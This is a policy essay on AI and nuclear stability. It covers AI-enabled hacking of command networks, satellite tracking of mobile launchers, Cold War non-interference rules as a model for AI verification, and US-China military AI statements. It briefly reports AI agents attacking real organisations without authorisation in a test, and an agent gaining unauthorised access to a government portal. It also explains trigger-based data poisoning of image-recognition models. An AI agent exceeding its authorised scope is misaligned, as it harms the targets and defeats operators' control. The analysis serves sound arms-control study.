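An attacker might not need to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. US nuclear command depends on more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, and the hardest to assess.

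Soviet nuclear command may have been open to interference for a time during the Cold War, long before anyone could use AI to look for flaws. Long and Green cite a claim that American eavesdroppers found a weakness in Soviet communications that would have let the United States block orders to Soviet missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviets apparently fixed the weakness at some point.

Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright. He points to Mythos as evidence that AI could find flaws an attacker could use to confuse or delay such a system, or to make its operators trust it less. Even a short delay would give an attacker time to find more launchers. But the simulated networks Mythos broke through were undefended, whereas a nuclear command network is probably among the best-guarded in any country, and parts of it may not be digital at all.

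The attacker would also have to trust an exploit that it had never tried on the real target. Testing it there might look like the start of a war, and a replica would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. A routine update could remove the flaw that the exploit relies on just before the attack.

Silencing the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may tell the commander to fire. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to set off retaliation if the leadership was killed. A state that feared losing its command network could rely more on arrangements like these, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

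### Entanglement

An intruder in a nuclear network may be there for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, because many of the satellites and radio links that nuclear forces rely on also serve conventional forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems entanglement. A satellite that watches for nuclear missiles can also detect conventional missile launches, so an enemy might want to blind it to win a conventional battle. The satellite's owner would lose its warning of nuclear attack and have no way of knowing why.

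Hacking makes intentions even harder to read. Buchanan's point that the same break-in can serve defence, spying or sabotage concerns ordinary networks, but it also applies to systems that carry nuclear orders, where the stakes are much higher. American hackers might enter a Chinese military network to learn whether China was planning a cyberattack, or to prepare for a war over Taiwan. If the network also served China's missile forces, China could reasonably suspect preparation for a first strike. It would have to decide quickly whether to disperse its launchers. If it did, the United States would see them moving by satellite and might think China was preparing to fire.

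AI could put a government in this position without anyone choosing it. An agent told to map a conventional command network might follow a connection into a nuclear one, particularly if its operators didn't know the connection existed. In AISI's July test, agents attacked real organisations without authorisation, so operators can't assume an agent will stay where they meant it to.

Submarine hunting poses a similar problem, because each improvement in AI sonar that helps the US Navy protect its ships would also make China's missile submarines less safe. In a Pacific war, the Navy would hunt Chinese attack submarines, and China's missile submarines are thought to patrol some of the same waters, including the South China Sea. Stefanick cites a recommendation that Washington weigh limits on hunting the missile submarines, even if this somewhat reduced its conventional advantage.

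Such misreadings are dangerous even if a disarming strike isn't feasible. Acton is among those who doubt that it is, and has written that mobile missiles hidden by a well-prepared enemy are "fiendishly difficult" to find.

### When intelligence analysis becomes a threat

Analyzing satellite images looks like the most harmless military use of AI. It destroys nothing, every major power does it, and Cold War arms treaties protected some spy satellites from interference. Accurate missile counts can also calm a rivalry, as they did in the early 1960s when American satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared.

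Satellite surveillance of mobile missile launchers was harmless largely because the pictures were slow to reach analysts. A launcher photographed 24 hours ago could have driven 720 km since then, so it might be anywhere within 1.6 million square kilometres. The picture still helps an analyst count launchers, but it is useless for targeting one. If the delay falls to five minutes, a picture from the same satellite can be used for targeting. A rival can see new satellites being launched but can't see an intelligence agency installing faster software, so it might never know when surveillance it had tolerated for decades became able to target its launchers.

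Promises about a system's purpose would do little to help, because conventional war needs nearly the same tools as attacks on nuclear forces. Lieber and Press note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary of their 2017 article, that modern armies depend on surveillance and precision weapons, which are also the foundation of a counterforce arsenal. They expect the United States to keep improving both whether or not it wants the ability to disarm anyone. Even if an American official honestly told Beijing that a new tracking system was meant to find conventional missiles, Beijing would still have to plan for its use against nuclear ones.

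Pimpale expects a state that lost confidence in its ability to hide its nuclear weapons to build more of them, prepare to launch them on warning, threaten the satellites used to track them, and perhaps sabotage the rival's AI. Sabotage might work against a frontier AI project expected to speed up all military engineering. It would probably do little against a tracking system already in service, because the system's image-recognition models could be small and easy to copy.

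China already seems worried about whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* finds that Chinese writings and deployments consistently show a desire for more survivable forces, and reports that China is building silos for some 350 new missiles by the 2030s. It also cites Israeli and Ukrainian attacks on expensive, unprotected strategic forces as a sign that survival is getting harder. China may have other motives for building silos, including prestige, so the silos don't prove that it fears AI tracking in particular.

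Lalwani doubts that an American president would simply trust an AI system's output showing where all of China's nuclear weapons were. She is probably right, and a president's scepticism is one of the better reasons to think deterrence will hold. But Chinese planners who relied on that scepticism would be staking their country's survival on a foreign leader's judgement, and they can build more missiles instead.

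## Cold War rules against interfering with spy satellites as a model for AI-enabled intelligence

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites when they were used to check compliance with arms treaties. Rivals have rarely agreed in writing to tolerate each other's intelligence gathering, so the promise is an obvious model for AI-enabled intelligence. A similar promise could plausibly cover software that counts missile silos and satellites that watch data centres. The model fits badly with AI that tracks missile launchers, and hardly at all with hacking.

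### What the two sides promised in 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited defences against long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of launchers for those missiles. Researchers had worked hard on ways to check compliance without access to the other side's territory, according to a State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

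Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement set out the same three duties in nearly identical words:

- Each side checks compliance with its own "national technical means of verification" (NTM), in keeping with international law.
- Neither side interferes with the other's NTM while they are doing this.
- Neither side uses "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by NTM.

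Neither agreement defines NTM or mentions satellites. In practice the term mainly meant imaging satellites, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) indicates, but it also covered radars and listening posts. The vagueness suited both governments, since the United States did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from space until 1978.

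The third duty did not require changes to existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so, but putting up a new roof to hide them would violate the duty. The American delegation stressed in a separate statement that the rule applied to places where submarines were fitted out or berthed.

The ABM Treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides could discuss doubts about compliance. Its agenda expressly included "unintended interference" with national technical means of verification (NTM), so a government whose satellite had stopped working could ask about it before assuming an attack.

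### Why the rule held

In 1962 Moscow asked the United Nations to declare spy satellites illegal. It dropped the demand the following year, by which time it had its own. The Soviets therefore tolerated American satellites at first because they could not stop them, and came to accept them once both sides had satellites that could be attacked. The 1972 agreements formalized the existing practice of leaving each other's satellites alone.

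It also helped that the limits covered things a satellite could count. The Interim Agreement banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles and capped missile submarines at 44 for the United States and 62 for the Soviet Union. Silos are hard to hide while they are being dug. Morić and Korda (2025) note in *Inspections without Inspectors* that a silo for an American Minuteman missile was about 24 metres deep and left a spoil heap of some 1,100 cubic metres. An analyst who received a photograph weeks after it was taken could still spot a new silo long before it held a missile.

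The practice outlasted its legal basis. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, the follow-up treaty of 1979, but both countries observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence. Similarly, nearly two years after Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty in the series, in February 2023, the State Department could still say "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can catch a large violation. The evidence is weaker for small violations, and American analysts also drew on what inspectors had learned in earlier years.

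It is hard to know how much of the restraint came from the rule itself, because attacking a superpower's satellites in peacetime would have been reckless even without a treaty.

### Where it was thin

The promise not to interfere protected national technical means (NTM) only when they were verifying a treaty. A satellite photographing a tank factory had no legal protection, and neither did a spy inside the factory. In practice, the promise protected more than treaty verification, because the same satellite photographed both missile silos and tank factories, and a rival could not blind it only while it was over the factories.

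The rule also let both sides build anti-satellite weapons, provided they didn't use them on the other's NTM. The Soviet Union tested satellite interceptors until 1982. In 1985, an American fighter launched a missile that destroyed an old American satellite.

The worst dispute was over telemetry, the measurements that a missile under test radios to its engineers. The other side could listen in and estimate the missile's weight and how many warheads it released, both of which SALT II limited. The treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), repeated the three duties and added an understanding that each side could encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification. It also banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification.

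The Soviet Union encrypted heavily. The U.S. Government (1984) concluded in a report to Congress that this violated SALT II, and the U.S. Government (1985) reaffirmed the finding. Because the treaty was unratified, it considered the encryption a breach of a legal obligation only before 1981, and of a political commitment from 1982.

The wording of the understanding made such a dispute likely. Only the side that is listening knows which signals it needs, and naming them would reveal what it can intercept. Moscow could therefore encrypt as it liked, and Washington would find it awkward to complain in detail.

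There were also accusations of outright jamming. *Violating SALT*, an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, alleged that the Soviet Union was interfering with American satellites during Soviet missile tests. The article is poor evidence that the jamming happened, because it cited unnamed intelligence experts and used the charge to argue for completing America's anti-satellite weapon. It still shows how a suspected breach of the rule could become a reason to build weapons against satellites.

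### From SALT to the end of New START

Negotiators kept the rule in later treaties and repaired some of its faults.

| Agreement | What it added to the 1972 rule | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | – | The United States withdrew in June 2002 |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | – | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Limits on telemetry encryption and silo shelters | Never ratified; both sides observed it until 1986 |
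| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Inspectors on the ground | Ended in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | Exchange of nearly all telemetry | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Extension to many countries | Not in force |
| New START, 2010 | Continued the rule alongside inspections | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

START I settled the telemetry dispute by requiring each side to hand over its missile test data, along with any playback equipment and formatting information the other needed to read it.

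The test-ban treaty was harder to agree on because it had many parties, most of them without spy satellites. According to *Article IV*, a commentary on its verification rules, some governments argued that national technical means (NTM) should not be an authorised way to check compliance. They lost, but their objection was reasonable because a promise not to interfere with satellites is worth most to countries that have them.

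New START's expiry ended the last promise in force between Washington and Moscow not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. Donald Trump declined and said he wanted talks that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Days after the expiry, Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Wolf (2026), in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). As reported, these offers concerned the number of weapons and did not renew the promise about satellites.

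Some protection remains, but the agreements that provide it do not ban blinding a spy satellite. The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. A 1971 agreement, which has no expiry date, requires each to tell the other at once about signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if the interference could lead to nuclear war, but it does not prohibit the interference itself. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which China has also joined, calls for consultation before activities that could harmfully interfere with another country's activities in space.

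The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* explains that if a warning satellite goes blind now, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun. It recommends a new mutual promise not to interfere with national technical means (NTM). CSIS's *A New Era* adds that American intelligence believes Russia is developing a nuclear-armed satellite to use against other satellites.

### What an AI version would protect

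*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), openly borrows the 1972 wording from the ABM Treaty. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would be banned. Parties would verify each other's compliance partly through national technical means (NTM), and would agree not to interfere with each other's NTM or deliberately hide what the treaty covers.

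Morić and Korda propose that the United States and Russia keep New START's nuclear limits without using inspectors. They would preserve the rule against interfering with each other's satellites, and each side would also make its weapons easier for the other's satellites to observe. A side might open its silo doors as a satellite passed, or paint codes on its bombers and mobile launchers. AI would help to find, classify and count the bombers.

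Each proposal covers half of the problem. Scher and colleagues would protect the means of checking on AI, whether or not those means use AI themselves. Morić and Korda would use AI to check on missiles but do not discuss protecting the software. A rule that shielded AI-enabled intelligence as such would be an extension by analogy, and might run roughly as follows:

- Each side may use satellites and other remote sensors, and software that analyses their data, to check an agreed list of sites. The list could include silos, bomber bases and data centres above a certain size.
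- Neither side may disable or blind those sensors, or tamper with the data or the software.
- Neither side may deliberately hide the features that the other has a right to check.
- A joint commission takes up suspected interference, including accidents.

The second point needs a definition of tampering. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025) identifies four threats to AI that reads satellite images: data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), model evasion (disguising an object so that the model misreads it), data inference (working out what a model learned from) and model extraction (copying the model). Jingjie He works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, so the subject has at least some attention in Beijing. The 1972 rule suggests treating the four threats differently.

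| Act | Nearest Cold War equivalent | Treatment under an AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Dazzling a satellite's camera or jamming its signal | Jamming | Interference, banned |
| Data poisoning | Slipping forged photographs into the other side's archive | Interference, banned |
| Model evasion, for instance with patterns painted on a bomber | Camouflage, or a shelter over a silo | Concealment, banned only for listed sites |
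| Data inference and model extraction | Stealing the analysts' manual | Espionage, neither banned nor protected |

The last row is a compromise. Stealing a model does not stop its owner from using it, but a thief who can study the model at length will find it much easier to fool.

Poisoning an AI model is harder to police than jamming or dazzling a satellite, because a poisoned model can go on giving plausible answers, while a dazzled satellite sends back a visibly ruined picture. Suppose an attacker adds training images in which every bomber with a certain mark on its wing is labeled "empty tarmac". The model may pass all its ordinary tests and miss only the marked bombers. Its owner might not find out for years, and might also blame a rival for mistakes the model made without any interference. A commission can't discuss interference that nobody has detected, so each side would still need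 people to check a sample of the images by hand.

The rule would also conflict with MAIM, whose escalation ladder includes covert hacking to sabotage a rival's training run. If the sabotaged model would later have been used to count missile silos, the same act would be both an accepted means of deterrence and a breach of the agreement. States could avoid this conflict by using small, separate models for verification and protecting only those. But the rule would also help MAIM by protecting some of the monitoring it depends on.

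### Watching data centres

Data centres are easier to see from above than most other parts of AI, and in that respect they resemble missile silos. Scher and colleagues think that a site with over 100,000 H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that many of Nvidia's H100 chips) is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth as large. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

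Data centres resemble missile silos less once they are built, because a silo has only one use and satellites can't see what a data centre's chips are doing. SALT II dealt with a similar problem in aircraft. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers nearly identical to its bombers, and it agreed to give them "functionally related observable differences", visible changes that showed they could not do a bomber's job. Nobody has an equivalent change that would let a satellite tell what a data centre's chips can be used for.

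The 1972 exemption for existing practices let shipyards keep their roofs. A similar exemption for data centres would let operators keep their roofs, encrypted traffic and locked server rooms. Together these hide nearly everything a rival would want to know, so a ban on new concealment would achieve little unless operators also agreed to reveal something, such as power readings or a record of the jobs their chips had run.

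*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, for example with special checking hardware in each data centre and one jointly trusted facility to process the results privately. This would be far more intrusive than leaving satellites alone, and closer to START I's exchange of telemetry.

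Scher and colleagues accept that national technical means (NTM) would not be enough and add whistleblower protection and short-notice inspections. However, each inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on satellites and spies.

### Launchers and networks

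AI that tracks mobile launchers also helps an attacker aim at them, which a count of silos does not. Mobile launchers were already a problem in the 1972 negotiations. The United States wanted to ban them but dropped the demand to get the Interim Agreement, adding only a statement that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

A non-interference rule that covered satellites tracking mobile missile launchers would require China to leave those satellites alone in a crisis, even while they were helping to aim missiles at its deterrent. A ban on concealment would also stop China from hiding its launchers with netting and decoys. No government that relied on mobile missiles would sign such a rule, or comply with it for long if it did.

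Hacking fits the model even less well. A satellite can photograph a country without entering its territory or airspace, whereas a hacker has to break in. Spy planes also had to cross Soviet borders, and the Soviet Union treated them differently from satellites, shooting down an American U-2 in 1960. A duty not to interfere would be absurd for networks, because removing an intruder would count as interference, and so might installing a security update that happened to lock the intruder out. States may continue to tolerate some network spying, but they could hardly promise not to interfere with it.

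### Protecting agreed targets or agreed data

The obvious response is to narrow the rule so that it protects only the observation of listed targets. China could then agree to let satellites count launchers in their garages but refuse to protect observation of them once they had driven off. START I worked partly in this way. On request, a side had to open the garage roofs and bring its mobile launchers into view, so the other side could count them without learning where they would go in a war. Morić and Korda's painted codes would serve the same purpose.

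A list of targets limits where concealment is banned, but not what the satellites can photograph. A satellite that photographs the garages on the list can also look for dispersed launchers, and AI can search both sets of images. China would have to choose between never interfering with the satellite and reserving the right to blind it in a crisis. Reserving that right would be safer for its missiles, but it would make the rule weakest just when a blinded satellite was most likely to be mistaken for the start of an attack. A list also leaves out secret sites, the sites a rival most wants to find.

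The alternative is to protect agreed data. Each side would share or display specified information, such as images of declared bases or electricity readings from declared data centres, and promise not to falsify it. Both could test their software on the same images, which would make some kinds of poisoning easier to catch. Commercial satellites would also help. Morić and Korda point out that a government can support an accusation with a commercial image without revealing what its own satellites can do, which avoids the problem Washington had over telemetry. The shared data would not cover launchers on the move, which is probably why a nuclear power could accept the arrangement.

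China would have little precedent to build on. It was not a party to the SALT or START treaties, and it signed but never ratified the test-ban treaty. But it now has a large fleet of observation satellites, as the Soviet Union did by 1972, so it has something to lose from interference. CSIS suggests reviving talks between Washington and Beijing on space security, which could cover interference with sensitive satellites. The two governments could begin with missile-warning satellites, without first settling anything about AI.

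## Military AI declarations and the Biden–Xi and Trump–Xi statements

The United States and China have no treaty on military AI, only a handful of short, non-binding texts, some shared with dozens of other governments and some agreed between their two presidents. Each text restricts very little, which could suggest, perhaps wrongly, that the signatories accept whatever it leaves out. If they do, these texts would be the first written lists of military AI that rivals have agreed to tolerate.

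### Declarations open to other states

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and revised it that November. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) reported that 54 other countries supported it. China and Russia are not among them.

The declaration bans no weapons and starts from the position that military AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". It calls on states to review whether their systems are lawful, test them, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. States should also give military AI "explicit, well-defined uses". A program that identifies tanks meets that standard easily. It is harder to see how ChatGPT Mil could, because its users decide its purpose with each prompt. Another clause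 calls for development methods "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", which gives each state's own staff, but not foreigners, a right to inspect them.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in the same month, drew a wider group. More than 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at The Hague in 2023. It recognised that states may fall behind militarily if they adopt AI too slowly and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it too early. The United States, but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024 that called for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI.

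The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed principles affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The signatories also agreed to share information about their oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". The United States and China both refused to sign, which RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) criticized.

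The two leading AI powers therefore dropped out one after the other as the texts became more specific. Politics in Washington probably explains part of this. Donald Trump objects to international AI rules in general and said so again in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Lima, November 2024

The United States and China have found it easier to agree on a single sentence. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024. Xi agreed after a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS.

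The only official AI talks in that period, held in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on AI chips.

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise, to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using them. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer at a Soviet warning centre, correctly judged a satellite alarm about incoming American missiles to be false. He was not deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, so the Lima statement would let a government give his job to an AI system, while the 2022 wording arguably would not. The Lima statement also does not restrict the use of AI to track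 missile launchers, which may frighten a nuclear power more than an automated launch order would.

Stokes (2025), a China specialist at CNAS, suggested extending the commitment to other nuclear powers and having officials work out how to implement and verify it. Verifying it would be very difficult because inspectors would need to see how information reaches a president or party leader in a crisis.

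### Washington, September 2026

After Geneva, the two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Mythos helped restart interest, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would talk. Xi's state visit to the United States in September produced a little more detail. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists, as item seven, a new AI dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with a session due in November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

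The White House version, quoted by Lonergan (2026) in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, differs slightly in that the dialogue and the channel concern "SI" (super intelligence). Trump prefers this name for AI in general, not only for systems vastly better than people. Officials on both sides presumably know this, but an ambiguous term is a poor start for a channel that will have to settle what counts as an incident.

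Separately, the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The talks were moving slowly in mid-November because of disagreements inside the American administration, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian report relaying the South China Morning Post.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

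Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which is much broader than an agreement on nuclear weapons alone. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

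The official Chinese account of the meeting is more general. In its Russian version, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. This is compatible with Bessent's description, but it does not mention armed forces and is presented as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two leaders. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

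Bessent's account of the conversation may be accurate, but a finance minister's television remark is a weak basis for a military commitment. Anyone who wants to hold China to that commitment will need a text that Beijing has published.

| Text | What it rules out | What it leaves alone | Who joined | Does it bind? | How is it checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No particular weapon; calls for legal review, testing and an off switch | All lawful military uses, including autonomous weapons | United States and 54 others; not China or Russia | No | Each state audits itself |
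| REAIM principles, February 2026 | No particular weapon; affirm human responsibility | Most military uses | 35 states; not the United States or China | No | Voluntary exchange of information |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | AI making the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI for warning, tracking, planning and conventional war | United States and China | No | No arrangement |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing | Everything | United States and China | No | No arrangement |
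| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Autonomous "major military actions", in Bessent's account | Smaller actions, and larger ones with a human involved | United States and, in Bessent's account, China | No | Unexplained |

None of the five statements in the table restricts the development of more capable models. A government could keep every promise in them while running a fully autonomous AI research programme, the project that MAIM's proponents most want to deter.

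### What counts as a "major military action"

Bessent's phrases set different thresholds. "Any military decisions" would cover a warship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile. Both navies have such guns and are unlikely to give them up, because a sailor may have only seconds to react. The word "major" presumably exempts these guns, but it could also exempt much more.

Ukraine's recorded drone hits in October averaged about 8,300 a day. No single hit was a major military action, but together they made up one of the largest campaigns of the war. Even if software chose every target, a government could argue that it had kept to the Shenzhen understanding because a general had ordered the campaign. In cyber operations, by contrast, an AI agent that followed a connection into the wrong network could shut down a power grid without anyone having launched a major operation.

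"Involved" is even vaguer. It covers the Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspect Lavender identified, and it would also cover an officer who approved a hundred targets with one click. US rules for autonomous weapons call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon has long said that this does not require a person to approve each shot.

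A clearer definition would help governments keep the promise, but it would do less to help their rivals check it. Cold War negotiators could limit things that satellites could count, but the damage from an attack looks the same whether an officer or a program chose the target. The attacker could produce logs recording a human's approval, and the victim would have no good way to tell whether they were genuine.

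### Whether a ban on one use permits the others

The permissive reading has little support in international law. Since the *Lotus* case of 1927, the usual starting point has been that states may do what no rule forbids. Armies were therefore already free to use AI for logistics or targeting, within the laws of war, before Biden and Xi met in Lima, and the statement could not make those uses more lawful. It might still be evidence that each government had accepted them politically, and toleration depends on that acceptance.

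The declarations contain some evidence of acceptance. The Political Declaration explicitly treats military AI as legitimate, but its supporters are largely America's allies and partners, whose acceptance was never in much doubt. The 2023 call to action is better evidence because China endorsed it, and a government that recognises the disadvantage of adopting AI slowly can't easily object to adoption itself. But the call is too general to show whether Beijing accepts a particular system, such as an AI that hunts for flaws in Chinese networks.

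Omissions from these texts are much weaker evidence of what states tolerate than explicit statements are. The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, and the November version dropped it. If omission meant permission, the United States and its 54 partners would have signalled that they accept automated nuclear launch. That conclusion is implausible, and a year later in Lima the United States affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

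The permissive reading also assumes a bargain, in which each side gives up one use and accepts the rest in return. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that Lima was not a bargain. In their account, each government already wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons and would have kept that policy whatever the other did, and the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. If neither side gave anything up, neither had a reason to accept the other uses in return.

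It therefore seems more likely that the texts are short because the parties could agree on nothing else. That fits the year of diplomacy before Lima, the failure in Geneva and the shrinking number of great powers at REAIM. The US and Chinese governments have also kept objecting to uses of AI that no statement bans. China's spy chief complained about Mythos in the same month that the two countries announced their dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that a continued American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

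Rivals can still come to tolerate an activity that their agreement leaves out. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. The two superpowers then carried out hundreds of underground tests, and each tolerated the other's, although nobody had endorsed them. The same could happen with AI that recommends targets for a human to approve. But the treaty had two advantages that the AI texts lack. It was binding, and air samples and seismometers gave each side a fair idea of where the other was testing.

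### Confidence-building without arms control

Lonergan sees the September agreements as confidence-building measures and thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control. They would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between the two, and they have no enforcement or verification. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals' conduct easier to interpret and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Bessent described the aim of the incident channel in similar terms, as "moving from opaque to more transparency".

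Her description fits the dialogue and the channel well. The Shenzhen understanding, which came two weeks after her article, is harder to classify. It purports to restrict what armies may do, as an arms control agreement would, but so far it has even less detail than most confidence-building measures. A Cold War agreement to give notice of military exercises at least specified what each side had to announce and when.

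The incident channel could be useful even if the two governments never agree on what is acceptable. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have assumed that American intelligence had sent the agent. A quick explanation through the channel could have prevented retaliation.

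Washington could just as easily send the same message if the intrusion were deliberate. To be believed, it might have to share the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, from which China would learn a good deal about how the model works. The company that ran the agent would also have to report the intrusion to its own government quickly. Neither government has published rules on any of this.

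A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, though such lines exist for crises of this kind. A channel for AI incidents may do better if technical staff use it routinely for small problems, so that a call does not look like an accusation.

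American analysts disagree about how far the talks should go. MacCarthy and Schonander want an exchange of technical methods for handling a few risks, such as AI-enabled hacking and unreliable models, with no concessions on either side. CNAS wants to include conventional weapons, arguing that if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with the other's, talking could help each side tell an accident from an attack. RealClearWire goes furthest, proposing a written and verifiable nuclear commitment followed by red lines for AI in battle management. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is cautious, favouring crisis channels and voluntary norms but warning against drifting towards enforceable limits on American companies.

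The disagreement is mainly about whether China would keep a formal bargain. The CFR thinks its record on arms control is poor, and CNAS, though it favours talks, cites the 2015 cybersecurity agreement as a reason for vigilance. Those doubts count against trading away anything valuable, but less against a phone line, since a country would lose little even if the other side misused it. For toleration, CNAS's agenda looks the most useful of the four, because it is the only one likely to get the two militaries to discuss systems they already operate before they have solved verification.

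### Acceptable uses in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The most sustained attempt to work out which uses each side could accept has been unofficial. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Participants in such talks, known as Track II, do not speak for their governments, so they can try out ideas that officials cannot yet endorse.

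The two teams soon found that they lacked shared definitions. Each compiled its own glossary of AI terms so that readers could see where the meanings differed. Their institutions published both glossaries in August 2024. No comparable glossary exists for the terms "major military actions" or "AI incidents".

The participants also agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and Brookings (2025) noted that Biden and Xi later endorsed the principle. It is hard to know how much the dialogue contributed, since the United States had held that position for years. But it probably helped that Chinese experts had already discussed the idea at length in a setting where no summit depended on the outcome.

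Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua have since written companion papers on what to do next. Sisson distinguishes governance regimes, which are meant to make an AI-driven crisis less likely, from preparedness regimes, which are meant to limit the damage once one has begun. Governance regimes require or prohibit certain behaviour, through anything from a joint statement to a binding agreement. By these definitions, the Lima statement belongs to governance and the incident channel mostly to preparedness.

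Sisson proposes ranking the possible causes of a crisis and starting with those at the top, though she concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely each one is. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao connects this to the security dilemma and argues that confidence-building will require the two countries to overcome it. That may be too much to require. Hotlines and notifications were worth having during the Cold War because the dilemma persisted.

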